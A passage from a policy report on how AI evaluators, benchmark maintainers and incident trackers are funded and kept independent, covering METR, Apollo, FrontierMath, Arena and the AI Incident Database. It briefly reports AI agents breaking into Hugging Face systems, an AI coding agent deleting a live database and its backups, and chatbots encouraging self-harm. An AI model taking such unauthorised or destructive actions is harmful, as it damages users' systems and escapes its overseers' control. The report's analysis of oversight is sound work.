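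Apollo has sought deeper access too. It argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development (Apollo Research, *Our blog*). In November 2026 Apollo described a four-month pilot in which six evaluators would work across OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models, and publish reports. Such a team can learn much more than one that gets a finished model shortly before release, but it also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

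### People whom the companies can hire

Evaluators need staff who understand how developers train their models and build safeguards, and developers want to hire the same people. Barnes wrote that recruitment was METR's main constraint and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made fundraising more important. On its *Careers* page, METR now promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, though base salary excludes the shares that have made many of those companies' employees rich. If one developer hired five of METR's 25 listed technical staff, METR would lose a fifth of that team even if its donors and access stayed the same.

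Friendships with a developer's staff can also make criticism awkward, as can hopes of a job there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from evaluating Anthropic because of such ties. People who move from developers to evaluators bring expertise as well as conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later co-founded the evaluator Guidelight.

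More donations can help METR match salaries, and Apollo can use its fees and offer employees shares, but neither can easily control where staff go next. US law imposes a one-year "cooling-off" period in auditing. If a member of an audit team takes certain senior financial jobs at a client, the firm generally can't audit that client until the period has passed. AI evaluators could apply a similar rule to staff who lead an assessment, though this would make recruitment harder.

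### What happened when companies paid their checkers

Apollo argues for fees on the grounds that evaluation should grow into a proper industry in which evaluators are paid fairly. Income would then rise with the number of tests, and managers would spend less time asking foundations for money. A paid contract could also guarantee access, a minimum testing period and the right to publish. Credit rating and auditing are the obvious precedents for what might happen next, because companies have long paid the firms that rate and audit them.

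Rating agencies originally sold their opinions to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two firms' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the increases came where the conflict of interest was greatest. This is good evidence that the source of payment can affect a judgement, though it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate.

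Defenders of issuer-paid ratings reply that an agency with a poor record loses investors' trust, and issuers then have no reason to pay it. They add that investors have their own interests, since a fund that holds a bond may not want it downgraded. Issuer-paid ratings are also free for everyone to read. During the 2008 crisis, agencies' ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better than their ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both.

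That last reply is less reassuring for AI than for finance. A few banks arranged many of the mortgage securities, so each brought the rating agencies a lot of repeat business. AI evaluators also have a few large potential clients. Reputation constrains evaluators less than it does rating agencies, because their judgments are harder to check. A bond eventually pays or defaults, but a model judged dangerous may never cause a disaster, and one judged safe may cause harm for reasons nobody tested.

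Financial auditing is a better model, but only because the law now does much to keep auditors independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and losses. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which put a listed company's auditor under a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors.

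These protections, and auditors' legal liability for negligent work, support the case for company-paid auditing, though auditors still miss some frauds. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion proved to be missing in 2020. But auditing has agreed standards, independent inspection and penalties, most of which AI evaluation still lacks.

The Enron case is directly relevant to Apollo's product business. Apollo is developing tools that monitor AI agents and plans to sell them first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents. Some of these companies may also be its evaluation clients. Apollo's published conflict rules, written before it announced the product business, restrict grants and investments from evaluation clients but don't mention product sales. Apollo could close this gap with a rule against selling monitoring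 tools to companies it evaluates, but it could lose some of its best customers as a result.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who can dismiss it

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who can dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts, as at METR | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | The developer, by ending access; donors can also stop paying |
| Fee from the tested company | The developer | The developer |
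| Fee through a neutral body | The neutral body | The neutral body |
| Levy on developers | The public agency that spends it | The agency, or the legislature that controls it |
| Licensed organisation under the draft Great American AI Act | Not settled, perhaps the developer | Not settled; the government could presumably withdraw its licence |

The pollution experiment in Gujarat and the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse both route fees through a neutral body, so that an evaluator doesn't have to please the company it tests. The evaluator's independence then depends on who controls that body. If developers appoint its directors, they can collectively pressure evaluators as a single developer could if it paid them directly. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law ordered a study first, and the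 financial regulator never introduced the system.

Security would be developers' one reasonable objection to an evaluator they had not chosen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A neutral body could require every evaluator to meet a security standard and let developers reject one on security grounds only for a specific, documented weakness. Without that limit, developers could use security as an excuse to reject strict evaluators.

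A levy would go further by making developers pay whether or not they liked the results. For example, a 0.1% charge on developers with combined sales of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, roughly twice the higher estimate of METR's staff costs. A compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers already pays for most of the US board that inspects auditors. A few large AI developers would still supply most of the money, but none could legally withhold its share after a bad report.

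The risk would shift to the agency that collected and spent the levy. A hostile government could replace its leaders or direct the money towards harmless topics, and a legislature could abolish the levy. Funding would also fall in a downturn unless the agency kept reserves or could raise the rate. A levy pays only for people and computers, so the law would have to require developers to give evaluators access to their models.

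The draft Great American AI Act would instead require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISSI, known as an independent verification organisation, but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer describes these duties but mentions no rule on who appoints or dismisses the auditor. If developers could choose any licensed auditor, they could still switch to a more lenient one, and licensing would exclude only the worst auditors.

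Licensing also lets the government put pressure on evaluators. It could withdraw a careless firm's licence, or threaten to withdraw the licence of a firm whose findings it disliked. After the halt on CAISSI's own reports in 2026, such a threat is realistic enough to justify fixed grounds for withdrawal and a right of appeal to a court.

The law could also make it harder for developers to drop an auditor quietly. A listed American company must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The same requirement for AI developers would end the option to withdraw without announcing it, which METR had to offer in its 2026 pilot.

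## Benchmark maintainers: Papers with Code, FrontierMath and Arena

Benchmark maintainers have to keep the same test running for model after model, whereas METR and Apollo often examine one model before its release. The maintainers' sponsors have caused three different problems. Meta stopped running Papers with Code, a public record of benchmark results. OpenAI paid for and owned FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and then announced a record score on it. Arena, a popular leaderboard, became a company that sells services to the developers it ranks.

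### Why a finished benchmark still costs money

Maintainers keep some questions private and run the tests themselves so that the answers stay out of models' training data. But testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer, so the questions become less secret over time. The maintainer needs either a contract that stops the developer from keeping the questions or a supply of new ones.

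Maintainers also have to correct mistakes in their tests. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. Once the leading models get close to that score, the faulty questions can decide their ranking. An expert has to check each disputed answer, and somebody then has to rescore the older models.

Testing new models adds to a maintainer's costs. If a hypothetical benchmark has 350 problems and each model attempts every problem ten times at $1 an attempt, testing costs $3,500 per model, or $210,000 a year for 60 models. Two engineers would add $700,000, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each. Staff cost more than testing in this example, but a single attempt can cost far more than $1 when an AI agent works on a task for hours.

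A single grant can pay for the first version of a test, but the maintainer has to find more money for a harder version whenever models start to do well on the current one.

### Papers with Code after Meta left

Papers with Code linked AI research papers to their code, data and results, so a researcher could look up the best published score on a task. Coursera, citing co-creator Robert Stojnic, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, though it may have been larger by the end. Meta, which had acquired the site, shut it down around 24 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA, a website intended to replace it. Users could find no official announcement or explanation at the time.

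The closure ended the regularly updated record of results and the interface that other programs used to retrieve them, so anyone whose software relied on it had to find another source. The old web address redirected to Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that did not offer the same catalogue.

The data survived because Papers with Code had released it under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it, provided they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. But nobody took over the whole service. CodeSOTA's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) found no direct replacement nine months after the closure. It directs users to the research search engine Semantic Scholar for details of papers and to CodeSOTA's own pages for benchmark results. CodeSOTA has an interest in emphasising the lack of a replacement, although others also noticed it.

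*Reviving Papers with Code*, a June 2026 post by Niels Rogge of Hugging Face (username nielz_r), describes his attempt to rebuild the site. He uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, and was checking the results himself when he posted. Automation takes much less work than entering results by hand, but it could copy errors from papers on a large scale, and one employee can check only a limited number of entries.

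The damage was fairly limited because the underlying papers are still public, so a successor can recover results that appeared during the gap. Meta could have reduced it further with little effort by giving several months' notice and handing the web address to a new maintainer. A successor to a secret test would need the sponsor's cooperation even more, because it could not rebuild the questions from public sources.

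### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, created FrontierMath to test models on difficult problems written by mathematicians. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and agreed terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out those terms. OpenAI owns the problems and can see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. Epoch therefore can't hand the test to a new maintainer without that permission, whereas Papers with Code's licence would have allowed such a handover.

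Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the funding but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the answers.

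Replying to the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said its contract had limited what it could say. It later clarified that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract prohibited only naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told the mathematicians before they contributed that the sponsor was an AI company, which was what mattered most to them.

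### What fifty hidden problems can show

OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Outsiders would struggle to prove a breach, so the main check is a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. If a model does much better on the other 250, it may have had an unfair advantage.

The check can detect only large differences. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n problems, the standard error of its score (the typical error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, that is 2.7 percentage points on 250 problems and 6.1 points on 50. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2.7² + 6.1²), or about 6.7 points. Even if the two sets are equally hard, a gap of less than about 13 points (two standard errors) could plausibly be due to chance.

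A model that had memorised the solutions would probably show a larger gap. A smaller advantage could go undetected, for example if a developer kept whichever version of a model did best on the known problems. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, since it has the questions.

Nobody could have used this check when OpenAI announced o3 with a score of about 25%. Epoch first referred to a held-out set, but later clarified that it was still finalising the 50 problems. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the test, and it had a reason not to, because its researchers would have learned less about their progress from a contaminated test. But the public had to trust OpenAI's report of its own score on a test that OpenAI owned.

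Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part. These changes address the secrecy but not OpenAI's ownership, and OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems. By January 2026, Our World in Data was publishing Epoch's results on a 350-problem FrontierMath, with a note that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can now discount OpenAI's scores, which they couldn't do in November 2024, but other developers still compete on a test for which OpenAI can see most of the answers.

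### How Arena became a business

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, avoids some of the usual costs by letting its users write the questions. A user enters a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. About 70% of the requests each month are new, according to LMArena, so developers can't simply train a model to memorise the test. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

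The site still has large bills. Arena pays other companies for access to their models and pays for the computing behind users' chats, images, videos and agents, as the investment research firm Sacra describes. A few students at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as a research project. It has since raised $450 million from investors:

| Date | Money raised | Value of the company | Annualised revenue |
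|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About a third of the January 2026 figure | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the University of California's investment arm helped lead the January round. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

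The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025 to give AI developers and other businesses detailed data on how models perform with its users. Customers pay for the contests, votes and requests they use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the chief executive acknowledges this income is not recurring. Annualised revenue projects income from a short period over a whole year, so a figure of $100 million would fall quickly if a few large developers tested less.

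In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, presents the revenue as the basis of a durable business and thanks users for sustaining "a free and independent platform". Arena does have some commercial reason to stay independent, because it sells data from its users' votes, and people might stop voting if they thought the rankings were for sale. But it also decides how often each model appears, when to remove it and what a developer may test in private, so it can favour a customer without changing any votes.

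### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The best evidence about such favours predates the paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, which does not name the company, one provider's 27 private tests led to a public model in second place on the leaderboard.

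Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the model's true level, while the score from a single submission would match that level on average.

Singh and colleagues also found that large developers received much more data from users. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, ten times the maximum for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Arena had also stopped using 205 models without telling their developers, although its official list of retired models included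 only 47.

Arena data can help a developer train for the test. In the researchers' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that frustration with how the leaderboard treated Cohere prompted the study. They have an interest in making larger competitors' scores look inflated. However, they had co-authors at universities, and they used Arena's published data, which makes their main counts easier to check.

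### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena disputed several of the findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge. The paper's experiment on ArenaHard therefore suggests that Arena data is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much that data would raise a score from human voters.

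A dispute over open models was largely about what counts as "open". Arena objected to a claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which Singh and colleagues put at 8.9% of the data. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's total. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the numbers, and the main question is whether two companies should receive about as much data as all open models together.

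Arena also denied having a secret policy, citing the rules for testing unreleased models published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard. Those rules did describe how the group handled such models, but Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear. Arena added that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Some of those tests were probably part of the researchers' own experiment, since they had submitted private versions to measure the advantage of private testing. Giving every developer an equal right to unlimited testing still helps the companies that can afford to build the most versions.

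Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of contests. Arena argued that the boost disappears as new votes arrive, and it objected that the paper's estimate of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. New votes do remove luck from a score, but not the advantage a developer gains by repeatedly adjusting a model to please Arena's voters, who may prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one. Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit, which it is for people who share its voters' tastes.

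The paper made five recommendations, and a year later Arena had clearly adopted one of them in the policy it published as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test result | Only the developer receives the results for an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No stated limit, subject to capacity |
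| Remove proprietary and open models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

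Since the favourable treatment began before Arena had paying customers, money cannot have been the only cause. Users wanted to try the newest models from the largest companies, and Singh and colleagues think Arena's concessions to those companies may have accumulated gradually. Paid testing gives Arena another reason to make concessions, though no evidence shows that a customer has bought a higher rank. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that the scores already influenced billions of dollars of investment, and the stakes are rising. In October 2026 Arena released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in everyday use, and a poor score on it could embarrass a customer more than a low rank for style.

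### Membership fees at MLCommons

MLCommons spreads the cost of its benchmarks among many companies. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and it also maintains AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In June 2026, MLCommons' *Our Members* put its community at more than 125 members, including companies and academics.

| Type of member | Annual fee | Joining fee | Vote |
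|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic | None | None | Yes |
| Nonprofit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |

MLCommons' *Get Involved*, from late 2025, lists these fees. Its *Join Our Community* gives the 2024 terms, under which a large company paid $75,000 a year.

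Suppose 40 large and 40 small companies pay these annual fees. MLCommons would receive $4.32 million a year, and losing one large member would cost it about 2%. The concentration index would be 0.018, equivalent to 55 equal funders. However, most of these companies sell computing equipment or AI services, so the same downturn would leave them all with less to spend.

When MLCommons took over the MLPerf tests, it made membership a condition of submitting results. A chip maker with a fast product can use an official result to attract buyers, so companies have less incentive to let others pay. By contrast, anyone can join the working group that develops AILuminate without becoming a member of MLCommons. MLPerf fees can therefore support safety work that few companies would pay for separately, but that work would suffer if MLPerf stopped attracting members.

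Voting members can lead working groups and stand and vote in MLCommons' elections. Under MLCommons' membership terms, members also take part in reviewing benchmarks. The published benefits do not include a veto over a benchmark or a result. A group of companies could still weaken a test by electing sympathetic leaders or by arguing in review against questions that their products fail. Academics can vote without paying a fee, which provides some balance, but a government agency that wants to use AILuminate in its policy can pay $90,000 a year and have no vote.

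The people who run a benchmark can also have ties to the companies it tests. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* lists two chairs for the AILuminate group. Joaquin Vanschoren is an academic in the Netherlands, and Peter Mattson is a Google engineer who is also president of MLCommons. Mattson's experience is valuable, and an academic co-chair helps. MLCommons could offer more protection by barring AI developers' employees from deciding which safety questions to keep secret and how to score them, while still accepting fees from their employers.

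## AI incident trackers

AI incident trackers record harm and near misses from AI systems in ordinary use, mostly by collecting news reports. Several widely used statistics are based on one tracker, the AI Incident Database. A small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database with two editors, and in January 2026 it appealed for companies to sponsor the database.

### From a news story to an incident number

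*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes between reports and incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with its own number and one or more reports attached.

Anyone can submit a report. An editor checks it against the original source and decides whether it describes a specific event that caused harm, or nearly did, and that would probably have gone differently without the AI system. The editor then searches the database for the same event under other names. If the event is already there, the editor adds the report to the existing incident. Otherwise, the editor creates an incident, picks its date, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever was harmed. The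 entry then appears on the website and in later snapshots, which are downloadable copies of the whole database.

Incident 1424 concerns an AI coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database in February 2026. One of its sources, report 7027 in the AI Incident Database, is a first-person account. On the evening of 26 February the author was updating a website with Terraform, a tool that sets up and removes cloud servers, but had left a file Terraform needed on an old computer. At about 11 p.m. an automatically approved command deleted the site's infrastructure, including the database and its backup snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving snapshot, and the author had the database back about 23 hours later.

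An editor has to make several judgements about such an account. The event qualifies as an incident even though the missing file was a human mistake, because the guide requires only that AI played an important part. It counts as harm rather than a near miss because the site lost its database for most of a day. Under the guide's rules, its date is 26 February, regardless of when the account was published. A magazine article about the same deletion would be another report under incident 1424. If the same agent deleted another company's database for similar reasons, that would be a "variant", meaning a distinct incident with the same system, cause and kind of harm. An editor who confused a variant with another report would either hide a second failure or count the first one twice.

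Software can collect articles and discard irrelevant ones, but it is much worse at deciding which articles describe the same event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two trackers for cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost fully automated, had 85 matching entries, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots. The AI Incident Database had 14 matches, eight of them individual cases. McGregor, the database's founder, co-wrote the paper, and the OECD search relied on preset filters that may have missed some cases. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that human editors are worth paying for.

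Volunteers can find stories, but the database is short of people to review them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog had built up in the review queue by 2022. Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, have also collected many incidents that still await entry, according to the database's website.

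### Who pays for the AI Incident Database

Tax filings show almost nothing about the database's budget. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a profile based on those filings, shows no revenue, expenses or employees for 2023. Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* repeats a filing's explanation that a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all the expenses. The Collaborative therefore spends money, but the filings don't show how much or what its editors earn.

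The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, initially sponsored the AI Incident Database. The Waking Up Foundation gave $550,000 in 2022 and Open Philanthropy gave $100,000. The Mozilla Foundation has also supported the Collaborative through its technology fund. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over development of the code (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024). The Collaborative kept control of the data. The database's website lists four of the institute's engineers on a page that is partly out of date. If UL withdrew, the Collaborative would keep the data and the code but would have to find new engineers.

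In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reports that users transferred enough data in November 2025 to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and that the hosting bill jumped in December. He doubts that philanthropy is suited to maintenance, but the Waking Up Foundation and Open Philanthropy both described their grants as support for maintaining the database, so foundations will evidently pay for upkeep, though perhaps not every year.

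McGregor's preferred solution is a one-year trial of sponsorship by companies that sell AI safety and compliance services, led by a firm called Trustible. Such companies already profit from the database. Some pay Google for advertisements that appear when people search for its web address, and the database gets none of that money. Sponsors would receive early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". They have less reason than AI developers to hide incidents, but they may sell more when AI looks dangerous, so they have an interest in a loose definition of harm. The Collaborative could let sponsors request features but leave all decisions about what counts as an incident to the editors.

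Funding trouble has not slowed updates to the AI Incident Database so far. It had more than 300 incidents in November 2022 and more than 750 in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). It had more than 1,200 in November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025), and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026. The database grew by about 20 incidents a month until September 2024 and by more than 30 a month afterwards.

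Much of that growth depends on Daniel Atherton, the lead editor. The website credits him with 902 new incidents, about 62% of the total, and with 3,336 of roughly 5,900 submitted reports. The concentration index for reports, calculated across people instead of funders, is about 0.35, roughly what three equal contributors would produce. If Atherton left, the database could slow sharply even if its funding continued.

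### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its AI incident monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process. The company Event Registry supplies clusters of news articles about AI. Two OpenAI models then sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and irrelevant stories, and a third writes the summaries and looks for duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or official finding months later is likely to become a separate incident.

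Automation makes the monitor cheap to run on a large scale, but it also makes the OECD dependent on suppliers. If Event Registry raised its prices or closed, the OECD would need another source of news. If OpenAI retired a model, the replacement might classify borderline stories differently and change the totals. The OECD also uses OpenAI's models to help decide whether stories about OpenAI's own products count as incidents. No evidence suggests that the models are biased towards the company, but the OECD could check by running a sample of stories through a competitor's model.

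AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is a smaller tracker that recruits volunteers. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public-interest project. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). AIAAIC publishes its records as a spreadsheet that anyone can copy, but beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes a notice that reserves the data on impacts for premium members. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) described it as actively maintained in May 2025 in *From Incidents to Insights*.

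| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| Who pays | Foundations and UL; company sponsors sought | OECD and the McGovern Foundation | Premium members; other funders unclear |
| Who does the work | Two editors, outside engineers, volunteers | Mostly software; staff numbers unclear | Volunteers; numbers unclear |
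| Licence | MIT licence for code, Creative Commons for contributed classifications | OECD terms of use | Unclear |
| Complete copy | Yes | No, 100 results at a time | Yes, except premium data |
| Updates | Faster than in 2022–24 | Daily | Active in May 2025 |

The AI Incident Database would be the easiest of the three to rescue. Its code repository includes instructions for restoring a full backup on another server, and its MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* puts contributed classification schemes under a Creative Commons licence. These licences don't give a successor rights to the news articles stored as reports, which belong to their publishers. Copying the whole OECD monitor would take at least 146 separate downloads, and the copy would soon be out of date.

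At least two apparently separate sources on AI incidents would run out of new data if the AI Incident Database stopped. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents an incident tracker that reclassifies the database's entries. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* uses the database's figures, which it takes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report.

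### What would be lost if a tracker closed

The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. Even at an assumed cost of $1 million a year, that is less than $2.50 per user. Closing it would save little money, and some of the damage would be permanent.

The AI Incident Database's founders modelled it partly on the CVE system, which gives each software vulnerability a common number. The database numbers incidents in the same way, so a researcher who cites incident 1424 can be sure that others will find the same event. If the database closed, the existing numbers would survive in its snapshots, but new incidents would not receive numbers. Researchers would describe those incidents in different words, and anyone combining two datasets would have to work out by hand which entries overlapped.

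Gaps in the record are harder to fix. Suppose 1,000 harmful events reach the news every year and a tracker records 40% of them. The tracker closes, and two years later a successor with a better search method records 60%. The annual count rises from 400 to 600, although the number of harmful events in the news hasn't changed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out when researchers compare two periods, but only if the method of measurement stays the same. The successor could correct for the difference by running both methods side by side for a year, but the old tracker's editors would probably have left by then.

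It could also search old news for the missing two years. Famous cases would be easy to find, but a local story about a wrongly suspended benefit might have disappeared from the web. The OECD has attempted a more limited repair, reclassifying older entries to match the classification method it adopted in November 2024. This can make entries from before and after the change more comparable, but it can't recover events the OECD never collected.

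### Whether mandatory reporting could replace trackers

A legal duty to report could supply information that journalists never see. In 2025, OpenAI published figures on how often its users showed signs of suicidal intent and how well its models responded. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million American conversations that year, up from 2.4 million in 2024. Relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to a third. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period, and from that count alone chatbots would seem to be getting more dangerous. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, which could be checked if those companies also reported their figures.

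Existing laws require much less than this. The EU AI Act makes providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report serious incidents to national authorities, and makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of frontier developers and mainly concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. They don't require public disclosure either. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. Incident 1424 would probably fall outside all these laws, as would many of the scams and wrongful decisions in public trackers, and criminals who use AI to clone voices won't report themselves.

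Companies also have a reason to report as little as they can, because a detailed record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. A legal duty to report would force some disclosure, but lawyers could still read "serious incident" narrowly. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts would be missing under any law, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs or may have destroyed them.

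McGregor hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with his database, but he concedes that after eight years they have not. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have long collected data on these and because such data threatens companies less than a list of injuries would. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms and set out a path to federal reporting. Like the bills on CAISSI, it will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass it. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for a national incident database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Federation of American Scientists among the other supporters.

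More laws requiring incident reports would produce more separate files unless authorities also had a duty to publish them. A single failure could lead to reports in Brussels, several European capitals and Sacramento, with no common number to connect them. Each legislature could also repeal its own requirement. The OECD argues that a central repository is still necessary when some countries make reporting compulsory and others leave it voluntary. Lawmakers could require authorities to publish a short summary of each report under a shared identifier. Public trackers could then link these summaries to news coverage and keep copies in case a government stopped publishing. If a tracker lost its sponsor, the legal duty would keep some reports coming.

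## The CVE programme's contract scare of April 2025

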